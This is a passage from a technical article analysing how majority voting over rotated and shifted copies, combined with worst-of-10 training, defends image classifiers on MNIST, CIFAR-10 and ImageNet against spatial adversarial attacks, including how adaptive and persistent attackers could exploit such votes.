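| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62% | 80.37% | 2.82% | 7.85% | +5.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random, 30° | 90.02% | 92.70% | 58.90% | 69.65% | +10.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random, 40° | 88.83% | 92.50% | 61.69% | 76.54% | +14.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10, 30° | 91.34% | 93.38% | 69.17% | 77.33% | +8.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10, 40° | 91.00% | 93.40% | 71.15% | 81.52% | +10.37 |
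| ImageNet | Standard | 75.96% | 73.19% | 31.42% | 40.21% | +8.79 |
| ImageNet | Random, 30° | 65.96% | 72.44% | 32.90% | 44.46% | +11.56 |
| ImageNet | Random, 40° | 66.19% | 71.46% | 33.86% | 46.98% | +13.12 |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10, 30° | 76.14% | 74.92% | 52.76% | 56.45% | +3.69 |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10, 40° | 74.64% | 73.38% | 50.23% | 56.23% | +6.00 |

An attacker could search the grid for a transformation that fools the base classifier or for one that fools the vote itself, which is a harder test of the defence. The settings MadryLab lists for its code include the 775-point grid but nothing for the vote, so they do not show which search produced the table's figures for the vote under attack.

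Engstrom and colleagues reported that the two defences together raised worst-case accuracy from 26% to 98% on MNIST, from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet. Most of the gain came from training. On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training with rotations up to 40 degrees raised accuracy under the grid attack by 68 points, and the vote added another 10. On ImageNet, training with rotations up to 30 degrees added 21 points and the vote added 4. On MNIST, training added 72 points and the vote added 0.6.

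How much of the gain comes from the vote and how much from worst-of-10 training depends on which is added first. On ImageNet, the vote adds 9 points to the standard network's accuracy, and training then adds 16. The vote adds less on ImageNet if training comes first, but on CIFAR-10 it adds more, with a gain of 10 points on the trained network and 5 on the standard one. The trained CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 29% of attacked images without the vote and 18% with it, so the vote removed more than a third of the errors left after training. On ImageNet it removed about 8% of them.

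The ImageNet results are fairly encouraging for someone who cannot retrain the network. The vote alone raised the standard network's accuracy under the grid attack to 40.2%, while retraining on random transformations of up to 30 degrees raised it only to 32.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. But on CIFAR-10, the vote alone left accuracy under attack below 8%, and even random training did far better. The vote also lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 12 points, although it raised the clean accuracy of all four retrained networks.

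Random training and worst-of-10 training differ most on ImageNet. When the attacker could only shift the image, accuracy was 60.4% for the standard network, 45.7% after random training to 30 degrees and 61.2% after worst-of-10 training over the same range. Against rotations alone, the figures were 45.0%, 47.3% and 61.1%. Random training lowered accuracy against shifts by almost as much as the standard network's usual random crops had raised it, and improved accuracy against rotations by only 2.3 points. Worst-of-10 training kept the resistance to shifts and added 16 points against rotations.

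On CIFAR-10, both kinds of training helped a great deal. Random training to 40 degrees followed by the vote reached 76.5%, higher than the 71.2% of worst-of-10 training without the vote. The first option avoids the sixfold training time but requires ten runs of the network on every image afterwards. On ImageNet, random training with the vote reached only 47.0%, below the 52.8% that worst-of-10 training to 30 degrees achieved alone.

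Even with the best combination, the vote plus worst-of-10 training, accuracy under attack is 12 percentage points below clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 18 points below it on ImageNet.

### Why the vote works better after training

Voting cannot correct a classifier that gets nearly all rotated and shifted copies of the attacked image wrong. Training can help by shrinking the regions of rotations and shifts that cause errors until they no longer fill most of the sampling range. Engstrom and colleagues' other attacks on the base classifier provide some indirect evidence that this happens.

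On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the worst-of-10 attack lowered accuracy by 72 points and the full grid attack lowered it by 90. Most images that could fail therefore failed within ten random tries, so bad transformations took up a good part of the attack range. After random training to 30 degrees, the worst-of-10 attack lowered accuracy by 10 points and the grid attack by 31, so two thirds of the damage came from transformations that ten random tries missed.

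If ten tries find no transformation that causes a wrong label, the image usually has few such transformations. Unless these cluster around the one the attacker picked, most of the ten copies in the vote will receive the correct label. The vote gained 5 points on the standard network and 11 on the randomly trained one, which fits this explanation.

The ImageNet results also fit this explanation. The standard network was less fragile there. An attack with ten tries lowered its accuracy by 28 points and the grid attack by 45, and plots of 50 images showed that the angles at which it failed formed separate patches. Even without retraining, it had rare errors that the vote could correct, and voting raised its accuracy by 9 points.

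On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the vote gained most on the randomly trained networks and less on the worst-of-10 ones. On ImageNet it added only 4 points after worst-of-10 training to 30 degrees, compared with 12 after random training over the same range, so the gains from the two defences do not simply add up. A plausible reason is that worst-of-10 training already removes many of the small bad regions, because it repeatedly trains on whichever transformation currently does the most harm. The vote then has fewer errors left to correct, and those that remain are more likely to lie in wide regions. This explanation is inferred from the accuracies, as Engstrom and colleagues did not compare the sizes of the remaining bad regions.

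### Why the vote hurt on MNIST

On MNIST, voting reduced accuracy under the grid attack from 26.0% to 18.8%, although by the reasoning above MNIST should have been an easy case. Ten random tries lowered the standard network's accuracy by 26 points, while the full grid lowered it by 73, so most of the vulnerable images were misclassified at only a small share of the rotations and shifts in the attack range.

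Without the vote, 26.0% of the test images were classified correctly at all 775 grid points. With the vote, only 18.8% survived the attack. So for at least 7.2% of the images, the vote failed even though the base classifier was right at every grid point. The copies that outvoted the correct label must have landed between grid points or beyond the attack range, or been misclassified because they were blurred and cropped a second time.

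Copies rotated beyond the attack range are the most likely cause of the problem. Engstrom and colleagues noted in a footnote that if an attacker rotates an image by 30 degrees, the defender's own rotations can take it to 45. The copies are then spread evenly between 15 and 45 degrees, so half of them are rotated past the attacker's 30-degree limit, which helps the attacker.

The shifts make this worse. When the rotation and both shifts of an attacked image are at their limits, a copy stays inside the attack range only if the defender's random draw moves all three back from those limits, which happens about one time in eight. The other copies are rotated or shifted further than any image in the attack range.

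Other figures suggest that the MNIST failures lie towards the corners. The standard network kept 90% accuracy under a grid of shifts and 71% under a grid of rotations, but only 26% when the attacker could combine them. Many digits therefore fail only when they are both tilted and off-centre. The network is reliable closer to the original position. On unattacked images, the vote over copies rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% labelled 98.7% of digits correctly.

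This resolves the apparent contradiction with the ten random tries, which measure how much of the whole attack range is bad. The vote depends instead on the area around the one point the attacker picked. A bad region in a corner can be a small part of the attack range and still fill most of the sampling range around an image the attacker has moved there. On ImageNet, the bad angles form patches with good angles on either side, so a small total share of bad angles favours the defender more.

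Engstrom and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to record the angle and shift of every misclassified copy and check how many lay outside the attack range. Another would be to repeat the vote but discard any draw that takes the image out of that range. An experimenter can do this because, unlike a defender, they know the attack.

### Training on a wider range than the attacker's

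If copies beyond the attack range weaken the vote, training the base classifier on larger rotations and shifts should help. The results table allows six comparisons between training to 30 degrees and training to 40, two for each data set. In all six, the vote has a more favourable effect with the wider range.

| Data set | Training | Change from the vote, trained to 30° | Change from the vote, trained to 40° |
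|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | −0.47 | +0.70 |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | −0.37 | +0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | +10.75 | +14.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | +8.16 | +10.37 |
| ImageNet | Random | +11.56 | +13.12 |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | +3.69 | +6.00 |

On MNIST, the wider range turns a small loss into a small gain. Each of these MNIST changes amounts to between 37 and 70 of the 10,000 test images, and the results include no measure of variation between training runs. Any one of the changes could be noise, but the agreement between all six comparisons is stronger evidence.

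Ten more degrees could matter this much because the wider training range covers many more of the copies. For an image attacked at 30 degrees, half of the copies exceed a training limit of 30 degrees, but only a sixth exceed a limit of 40. When shifts are included, about 12% of the copies at a corner of the CIFAR-10 attack range fall inside the narrower training range, and about 54% fall inside the wider one. A base classifier trained over the wider range has therefore seen images like most of those copies, but not like the ones near 45 degrees.

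Even without the vote, wider training raised accuracy under the grid attack by 0.6 to 2.8 points in five of the six comparisons, perhaps because transformations at the edge of the attack range then fell inside the training range rather than at its edge. In the sixth, worst-of-10 training on ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The vote closed nearly all of this gap, leaving the two networks at 56.5% and 56.2%. This is the clearest sign that wider training helps the vote in particular, since the network that was weaker without the vote gained more from it.

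The choice of training range therefore depends on whether the defender intends to vote. For the base classifier alone, the attack range is a natural choice. A defender who votes will rotate and shift the incoming image again, so the classifier must handle the attacker's and defender's transformations combined, which for these settings means 45 degrees and about 15% of the image size. Engstrom and colleagues trained only up to 40 degrees, with shifts of up to 4 pixels on the small images and 32 on ImageNet, so their results do not show whether covering the full combined range would have helped further. A wider range also gives the network more to learn, which may reduce clean accuracy, as worst-of-10 training to 40 degrees on ImageNet reached 74.6% compared with 76.1%.

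## Choosing the copies, combining their predictions and paying for them

A defender using the vote has to choose how many copies to make, which transformations to sample and how to combine the copies' predictions into one label. Researchers have compared many of these options since 2019, but mostly on clean images or under pixel attacks, so few of their figures apply directly to an attacker who rotates and shifts the image.

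### Running time

A vote over $k$ copies needs $k$ forward passes of the base classifier, and Engstrom and colleagues say this multiplies the running time by $k$. The delay can grow by less than that, because a graphics processor can run all the copies as one batch if they fit in its memory.

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports timings for SmolVLM2, a model with 2.2 billion parameters that answers questions about images. A single run took 1.43 seconds. Running eight altered copies of the image and question in one batch and averaging their predictions took 2.99 seconds, roughly twice as long, while the model produced about eight times as many word fragments. Batching does not reduce the total computation, so energy use probably grows more nearly in proportion to the number of copies, and a server already at capacity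 gains little from it.

Making the copies can take longer than classifying them. *Simple Post-Training Robustness using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest* (Cohen and Giryes, 2024) used 256 copies of each image. For one small photograph, an ordinary processor took 3.32 seconds to make the copies, and the network classified them in 0.25 seconds. The copies also had random colour changes, blur and noise, so rotations and shifts alone should be quicker, and a graphics processor can also compute them.

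Extra copies reduce the influence of luck on the vote. With two possible labels and a 60% chance that each copy is classified correctly, the correct label wins outright in 63% of votes over ten copies and 97% of votes over a hundred. If the chance is 40%, it wins 17% of the time with ten copies and about 2% with a hundred. More copies therefore help on images where the correct label is the most likely prediction, and make failure more likely on the others. Proofs about the vote need far more copies.

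### The effect on clean accuracy

The vote lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 12 points but raised the clean accuracy of the retrained ones. Engstrom and colleagues' other measurements may explain this difference. The table compares accuracy on unaltered images, on images with one random transformation from the attack range, and on unaltered images with the vote.

| Data set | Training | Unaltered | One random transformation | Vote |
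|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random, 40° | 88.8% | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10, 40° | 91.0% | 92.1% | 93.4% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet | Random, 30° | 66.0% | 68.6% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10, 30° | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.9% |

The vote raised clean accuracy only where the base classifier did better on transformed images than on unaltered ones. This holds for all fifteen networks tested, including the five for MNIST, where the vote always lowered clean accuracy slightly.

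One possible reason the network does better on tilted pictures is that, after training on random rotations and shifts, it has mostly seen images with black edges and blur from interpolation, so an untouched photograph may differ slightly from what it was trained on. Engstrom and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, defenders can run a check that takes little compute. They can classify one random copy of each image in a labelled set and, if the copies score higher than the originals, expect the vote to raise clean accuracy.

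Worst-of-10 training and the vote together raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.8 points over the standard network without a vote. On ImageNet they lowered it by 1.0 points when training used rotations of up to 30 degrees, and by 2.6 points when it used rotations of up to 40 degrees.

These net figures combine corrected predictions with new errors. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) averaged predictions over flipped, cropped and enlarged copies of ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose overall, but for the ResNet-18 network, a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed came out wrong.

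### Counting labels or averaging scores

A majority vote doesn't use the base classifier's confidence in each prediction. Suppose the classifier assigns 55% to deer and 45% to horse on three of five copies of a horse picture, and 95% to horse on the other two. The vote returns deer by three to two. The average probability of horse is 65%, so averaging the probabilities returns horse.

Another option is to average the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Logits have no upper limit, so one extreme prediction can outweigh the rest. If the network assigns horse a probability of 70% on nine copies and deer 99.99% on the tenth, voting and averaging the probabilities both give horse, but averaging the logits gives deer.

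In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) compared voting, averaging logits and averaging probabilities on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with and without a pixel attack. Each copy went through a random sequence of up to 14 transformations, drawn from 18 types that included noise, blur and geometric changes. Averaging probabilities was the best compromise, because voting had poor accuracy on clean images and averaging logits had poor accuracy under attack. They made it their default, with 20 copies, but published the comparison only as plots. Averaging logits may be weak because logits have no upper or lower limit, so an attacker can change the prediction by pushing a few copies to extreme scores.

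On clean images, averaging the copies' logits works about as well as averaging their probabilities. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) classified microscope images of tissue using 15 pretrained networks and eight rotated or mirrored copies of each image. The two averaging methods gave the same gain to within 0.01 points, while a majority vote gave a gain about 30% smaller.

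Kaya and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities of each word fragment as the model wrote scored higher than voting over the eight finished answers, but the whole gap comes from one benchmark. Across all nine benchmarks, probability averaging scored 47.9 on average and voting 40.9. On AI2D, a multiple-choice test, averaging scored 68.8 and voting 3.6. On the other eight, averaging scored 45.2 and voting 45.5.

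Engstrom and colleagues measured only the vote, so their results don't show whether averaging probabilities would do better against a spatial attack. Averaging should help if the base classifier is less confident about the copies it gets wrong, such as those tilted beyond its training range, but would do harm if it is confidently wrong at those angles.

### Learned weights

Shanmugam and colleagues replaced the equal weights of an ordinary average with learned ones. If $a_{m,c}$ is the base classifier's score for class $c$ on copy $m$, their combined score is

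$$s_c = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_{m,c}\,a_{m,c}, \qquad \theta_{m,c}\ge 0.$$

A simpler version gives each copy one weight, which applies to all classes. The researchers left the network unchanged and fitted only the weights, minimising the usual training loss on labelled images. They used 40% of each test set to fit the weights, 10% to choose between the two versions, and the remaining 50% to measure accuracy.

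The benefit of learned weights depended on the dataset. On Flowers-102, a set of photographs in 102 flower classes, the small network MobileNetV2 scored 90.3% on single images, 90.5% with a plain average over 30 copies and 92.6% with learned weights. On ImageNet, scores with learned weights ranged from 0.3 points below the plain average to 0.3 points above it, depending on the network.

Crops explain part of the difference between copies. A crop makes small or off-centre objects more prominent, so the averaged prediction for a picture of a palace may be "dome". Crops also remove the feature that identifies some flowers, such as the white stamen of a bougainvillea. On ImageNet, the learned weights excluded all copies enlarged by 10%. Random shifts also push content out of the frame, so voting over shifted copies has a similar problem.

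Weights can also reduce computation, because the defender can skip any copy whose weight is zero. From a list of 128 transformations, the method kept 37 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 20 on Flowers-102. Weighted copies can also let a smaller network replace a larger one. On Flowers-102, MobileNetV2 with weighted copies beat a single run of ResNet-50, which has about seven times as many parameters and scored 91.7%. The smaller model needs less memory, but this approach doesn't save computation because MobileNetV2 had to run 30 times.

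Shanmugam and colleagues tested no attacks, and there is reason to doubt that fixed weights would help against rotations. The most useful copies are those that undo the attacker's rotation. If the attacker turns a picture 25 degrees clockwise, these are the copies that turn it back anticlockwise, and vice versa. Weights learned from upright pictures cannot favour the correct direction in both cases.

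Some weighting schemes cannot work as a defence. *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* describes one, in a 2026 comparison, that blends the copies' weighted average with the prediction for the original image, but limits the blend so that the original label never changes. This can improve the confidence score attached to a diagnosis, but it cannot correct a wrong label.

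### A random forest on the copies' outputs

Cohen and Giryes trained a second classifier to combine the predictions for all 256 copies. It was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each a sequence of simple tests on the input values, and it took the logits of every copy as input. They trained it on copies of clean images and of images altered by ten kinds of pixel attack, using 7,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and measured accuracy on the other 2,500. They left the base classifier unchanged, and fitting the forest took 71 seconds.

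The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-34 network. The first attack ignores the copies. The second averages gradients over 256 random copies at each step but ignores the forest. The third uses full knowledge of the defence. All three are pixel attacks that can change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. TRADES is a method of training a network to resist such attacks.

| Classifier | Clean | Attack on the network alone | Attack with averaged gradients | Attack with full knowledge |
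|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | 94.9% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Sum of logits | 91.7% | 72.8% | 5.1% | 8.4% |
| Random forest | 93.8% | 77.9% | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| TRADES network | 86.6% | 71.8% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| TRADES network with forest | 84.3% | 76.2% | 73.5% | 82.8% |

Summing the logits had lowered clean accuracy by three points, and the forest recovered two of them. The forest also did better than summing against an attacker who ignored the copies, but adaptive attackers defeated both rules. Cohen and Giryes suggested that a defender could retrain the forest often and treat it as a secret key. Their figures give little support for this, because accuracy was even lower when the attacker ignored the forest than when the attacker knew it.

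With the TRADES network, the forest's lowest accuracy in the table is 73.5%, compared with 71.8% without it. This gain may not be real, because the two adaptive attacks took only ten steps, whereas the first attack took a hundred. Sitawarin and colleagues found that their attack on random transformations needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy began to level off.

### Averaging over every shift

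The methods described so far combine copies chosen at random or by hand. Averaging over a complete set of transformations can instead give a guarantee. The simplest such set is all the cyclic shifts of an image, in which pixels pushed out at one edge return at the opposite edge. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 cyclic shifts, including the one that leaves it in place.

Let $G$ be the set of all cyclic shifts, let $f(x)$ be the base classifier's probabilities for an image $x$, and let $F$ be their average over $G$. For any cyclic shift $h$ that an attacker applies,

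$$F(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(gx),$$

$$F(hx)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(ghx)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g'\in G} f(g'x)=F(x).$$

The middle step holds because shifting by $h$ and then by every $g$ in turn produces each cyclic shift exactly once, so the attacked image and the original give the same copies in a different order. The same argument applies to a majority vote over all the shifts.

A classifier that votes over every cyclic shift of an image gives all shifted versions the same prediction, right or wrong, so its robust accuracy against cyclic shifts equals its clean accuracy. This takes 1,024 forward passes for a CIFAR-10 image and 50,176 for an image 224 pixels wide. Drawing a few shifts at random from the complete set takes fewer passes and keeps part of the guarantee. The chance that a copy receives a given label is then the same for the original and the attacked image, so their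 predictions can differ only because of the random sampling.

The sampling range of the 2019 vote doesn't have this property. The copies of an upright image and those of the same image rotated by 30 degrees share only the endpoint at 15 degrees, so whether their votes agree depends entirely on how the base classifier behaves over the wider range.

### Cropping and interpolation

Ordinary shifts destroy part of the image, so the proof would not hold for them even with a wider sampling range. Moving an image three pixels to the right and then three to the left leaves three black columns where part of the picture used to be. On a 32-pixel image, a diagonal shift of three pixels in each direction removes 18% of the picture. No later shift can restore the lost pixels, so the copies made from the attacked image don't match those made from the original.

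Rotations also cut off the corners and introduce interpolation error, the difference between transforming a pixel image twice and applying the combined transformation once. For example, if a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 is shifted by half a pixel using bilinear interpolation, the bright value spreads over two pixels as 50 and 50. A second half-pixel shift in the same direction spreads it over three, as 25, 50 and 25. A single shift by one whole pixel would have kept the 100 intact.

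Turning an image by 15 degrees twice blurs it more than turning it by 30 degrees once. The proof requires $ghx$ to be exactly the same image as some $g'x$, but interpolation makes them slightly different. A network may still give both the same label, though this has to be tested or proved separately. Averaging over the full circle would not remove the interpolation error, and it would make the network confuse handwritten 6s with 9s.

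Quarter turns and mirror images of a square image move every pixel exactly onto another pixel's position, and nothing leaves the frame. Chen and colleagues used the complete set of eight, which suits tissue images because tissue has no natural upright position. On clean images, averaging the predictions added 0.30 points of accuracy for networks pretrained on tissue images and 1.28 points for general-purpose networks, at eight times the computation. Most of that gain came from the flips. The guarantee does not help against rotations of up to 30 degrees, because the only member of the set within that range is the unchanged image.

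### Shift invariance in a single pass

A network's layers can also be designed to make it exactly invariant to cyclic shifts, which avoids the repeated passes. Chaman and Dokmanić proposed one such design, adaptive polyphase sampling, in 2021. Convolutional networks usually shrink their internal grid of values by keeping every second row and column, and adaptive polyphase sampling changes this step.

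Ordinary networks lose shift invariance when they downsample, for example by keeping every other value. In the row 1, 9, 2, 8, keeping the first and third values gives 1 and 2, which average 1.5. A cyclic shift of one position to the right turns the row into 8, 1, 9, 2, and the same rule then keeps 8 and 9, which average 8.5.

Adaptive polyphase sampling divides the row into its two interleaved halves and keeps the half with the larger overall magnitude. It keeps 9 and 8 from the original row, and 8 and 9 from the shifted row. Only the order differs, so an average at the end of the network gives 8.5 both times. In two dimensions, the network chooses among four interleaved grids. The convolutions must also wrap around at the edges, so that shifting the image only shifts their output.

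The design provides the guarantee for cyclic shifts in one pass instead of 1,024, but the guarantee has the same limits. Ordinary shifts still remove content at the edge, and shifts by a fraction of a pixel still cause interpolation error. The guarantee also does not cover rotations. Chen and colleagues built a different kind of network, whose output stays the same under quarter turns and mirror images. As expected, averaging over the eight copies added 0.00 points to its accuracy. Neither design gives a guarantee for an image rotated by 20 degrees, so a defender would still need training, a vote or both.

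### Fewer or better copies

Recent work, mostly aimed at raising accuracy on unattacked images, has looked for ways to use far fewer copies. Methods that adapt a vision-language model to each incoming image often use 64 altered versions of that image. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2026) tested one such method with as few as six versions and reports that performance levelled off well before 64.

Other researchers select copies by quality. A common score is entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one label. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) reports that such scores did no better than chance where accuracy could still improve. Ranking crops by how much of the image each one contained worked better on a benchmark of 15 data sets. This amount is already available because the software makes the crops. A defender who rotates and shifts copies could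 similarly favour those that lose the least of the incoming image, but could not tell what the attacker had already pushed out of the frame.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) treats agreement between copies as a sign that a prediction is reliable. It applies a smoothing or frequency filter to every altered copy, which weakens the fine patterns that pixel attacks add. A rotation adds no such patterns for the filters to remove. Agreement can also mislead under a spatial attack, because an attacker who finds a wide range of bad angles will get most copies classified with the same wrong label.

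Chen and colleagues saved computation by classifying each image once and making the other seven copies only if the prediction was uncertain, meaning its entropy exceeded a threshold. For networks pretrained on tissue images, on a data set with 31 tissue classes, copying 21% of the images kept about 85% of the gain in accuracy, and copying 46% kept all of it. If the first prediction is reused, copying 21% takes about 2.5 passes per image on average and copying 46% takes about 4.2, compared with eight when every image is copied.

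The rule works on clean images because averaging rarely changes a confident prediction. An adaptive attacker could exploit it by searching for a rotation and shift that makes the base classifier wrong and confident. The defender would then accept the first label without a vote. Chen and colleagues did not consider attackers, and anyone using their rule as a defence would have to measure how often such transformations exist.

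## Attackers who choose a rotation or shift with the vote in mind

A spatial attacker who knows about the vote has the same range of rotations and shifts to choose from. But the attacker now needs a transformation for which the base classifier also gets most nearby transformations wrong, rather than any transformation that fools the base classifier.

### Searching for the middle of a bad region

Let $y$ be the correct label of the image $x$, $A$ the attack range and $S$ the sampling range, and let $V$ return the majority label of ten copies. The adaptive attacker looks for the transformation $a$ that achieves

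$$\max_{a\in A}\;\Pr_{t_1,\dots,t_{10}\sim S}\Big[V\big(t_1(a(x)),\dots,t_{10}(a(x))\big)\neq y\Big].$$

Suppose the attack and the defence use only rotation, and the base classifier mislabels a picture of a horse between −22 and −18 degrees and again between 10 and 28 degrees. A grid attack on the base classifier that starts at −30 degrees stops at −22, the first angle it tries that gets a wrong label. The defender's copies then fall between −37 and −7 degrees, only 13% of them get a wrong label on average, and the vote is right about 99% of the time. An attacker who takes the vote into account skips the narrower range and picks 20 degrees. The copies then fall between 5 and 35 degrees, 60% of them get a wrong label, and with two possible labels the vote is right only 17% of the time.

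Estimating the failure rate of one transformation from 100 random copies takes 100 forward passes, or 77,500 for all 775 points of the 2019 grid. An attacker with full access needs far fewer, because turning a picture by 20 degrees and then by 5 is nearly the same as turning it by 25. They can run the base classifier once at each point of a wider grid, which covers the attacker's and the defender's transformations combined, and average the results around each candidate. On CIFAR-10, a grid with steps of 2 degrees out to 44 degrees and steps of one pixel out to 4 pixels takes 3,645 passes. Interpolation error and cropping make these averages approximate, so the attacker would still check the best few candidates against the real vote.

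Gradient attacks might also work better against the vote than they did against the base classifier, because averaging the loss over the sampling range flattens the narrow peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. Engstrom and colleagues ran their gradient attack only on single networks, so they did not test this.

The images most at risk are the sizeable minority that the base classifier got wrong at 20% or more of the grid points. The sampling range takes up only about 11% of the volume of the attack range on MNIST, 14% on CIFAR-10 and 19% on ImageNet. A misclassified region that covers 20% of the attack range is therefore larger than the whole sampling range, and if it forms one compact block, an attacker who aims at its centre can get nearly every copy mislabelled. Even a block half the size of the sampling range, or about 5% to 10% of the attack range, could put the vote in doubt.

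The shape of the bad region matters as much as its size. If the same 20% is scattered evenly in small patches, only about a fifth of the copies will be wrong wherever the attacker aims, and the vote will usually be correct. Engstrom and colleagues counted the bad points for each image but did not report how many were adjacent. Their plots show separate patches, which favours the defender, but cover only rotations, not shifts.

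### What the 2019 grid attack searched

The published accuracies for the vote under attack, such as 81.5% on CIFAR-10, could have come from several different searches:

| Search | Meaning of the published accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grid on the base classifier, then one vote on the image it finds | Too high for an adaptive attacker, who would search the vote |
| Grid on the vote, new copies at every point, one wrong vote counts as a success | Accuracy against an attacker who gets 775 tries |
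| Grid on the vote, the same ten copies at every point | Accuracy against an attacker who knows the draws |

Neither the paper nor MadryLab's list of settings shows which of these it was, or whether the defender redrew the copies at each query. The paper claims gains against "adaptive" attackers, but elsewhere it calls queries "non-adaptive" if they are chosen at random, without regard to the model's answers. An adaptive attacker in that sense could be one who searches a grid without knowing about the vote.

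The vote lowered accuracy under attack on MNIST from 26.0% to 18.8%, which narrows the possibilities a little. A search against the base classifier finds no wrong label for the 26.0% of images that survive the whole grid. If the attacker had then left those images unchanged, the vote would have labelled nearly all of them correctly, and accuracy under attack would have stayed near 26% or risen. So the attacker either searched against the vote, or searched against the base classifier and used the transformation with the highest loss when no label was wrong. The first explanation seems more natural, since the paper defines the grid attack as a search for a wrong prediction, but the figures are consistent with both.

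### Lucky failures

If the search did query the vote with new copies each time, some of its successes were luck. Suppose that at every grid point the vote has only a 0.1% chance of an unlucky draw. The chance that at least one of the 775 votes goes wrong is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{775}\approx 54\%.$$

This failure rate is realistic for a vote over ten copies. With two labels and ties broken at random, a base classifier that is right on 90% of copies produces a wrong vote about 0.09% of the time. An evaluator who counts any wrong vote as a successful attack would therefore count about half of such images as successfully attacked, even though no single rotation or shift makes a wrong vote much more likely. With a hundred copies, the vote on these images would almost never be wrong.

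A lucky success rarely repeats, because the defender draws new copies each time the evaluator submits the attacked image, and the chance of another wrong label is still 0.1%. A transformation in the middle of a bad region produces a wrong label repeatedly. On an image like this one, a first pass over the grid produces fewer than one lucky success on average, and the evaluator could easily identify it by submitting each successful transformation another 20 times.

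Two accuracies can be reported, depending on how many submissions the attacker gets. The accuracy against an attacker with a single submission is how often the vote is right on new draws, using the worst transformation for each image. If the attacker can keep submitting, an image counts as safe only if the vote is right on every try, because one chance failure is enough for the attack to succeed.

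### Attackers who resubmit the same image

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied this second kind of attacker. They assume that queries take few resources and carry little risk, and that one misclassification is worth a lot. The attacker sends the same input repeatedly and needs to see only the label. They call the effect the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

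If a random classifier labels an image correctly with probability $p$, it labels the image correctly on all of $N$ independent submissions with probability $p^N$. For $p = 0.9$, the chance of getting 22 submissions all correct is about 10%. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the image. Fixing the random draws once, before any attack, leaves a 90% chance that the image is always labelled correctly and a 10% chance that it is always labelled wrongly. Lucas and colleagues describe random classifiers as always more vulnerable to a persistent attacker. That is true on average over the possible fixed draws, but a particular set of fixed draws can mislabel a particular image every time.

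Their experiment used randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over copies with random pixel noise instead of random rotations. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, shuffled the results into groups and took the majority label of each group. For comparison, they fixed the random seed so that every prediction used the same noise. The attacker repeatedly submitted the unaltered test images. Accuracy fell as submissions increased with random noise but not with fixed noise, at every group size they tried, including the 100 copies that the original defence used.

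The argument also applies to random rotations and shifts, because it does not depend on the kind of transformation. The size of the effect does not carry over, because it depends on how many images have a $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. A spatial attacker can also search for a promising transformation and submit it repeatedly. A transformation that fools the vote only 5% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 submissions.

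### Fixing the copies

The obvious remedy is to use the same ten rotations and shifts for every image. Lucas and colleagues recommend that defenders avoid randomness where they can, and they tested what three defences lose by doing so. Their tests used pixel attacks on defences that add noise, so they are only indirect evidence about rotation votes.

For randomized smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally accurate under attack once the vote used about five copies. Lucas and colleagues concluded that the protection came from combining predictions near the original image and that randomness added nothing. A second defence, which adds noise and then refines the image with a trained model, also behaved almost identically in both versions. The third, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to reconstruct images from noise). It kept 88% accuracy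 with random noise, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns and 67% with a single fixed pattern. Three fixed patterns were enough to match the random version.

The 21-point drop for a single pattern is the best evidence in these tests that an attacker can exploit fixed draws. Lucas and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows the draws can optimise against them, instead of having to succeed on average over unknown ones. They also note that the usual proof of robustness for randomized smoothing does not apply to fixed draws, because it relies on fresh ones.

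Fixed copies would make a spatial attack on a rotation vote easy to plan. The attacker could compute the vote at all 775 grid points with 7,750 forward passes, and would know that any transformation that succeeded once would always succeed. Suppose small bad patches cover 20% of the combined range and all produce the same wrong label. At any one grid point, the chance that at least six of the ten fixed copies land on bad patches is 0.6%. If the 775 points were independent, there would be a 99% chance of success at one or more of them. Neighbouring points are not independent, so the true chance would be lower. With random copies, a transformation that beat the fixed copies would get the correct label on most attempts.

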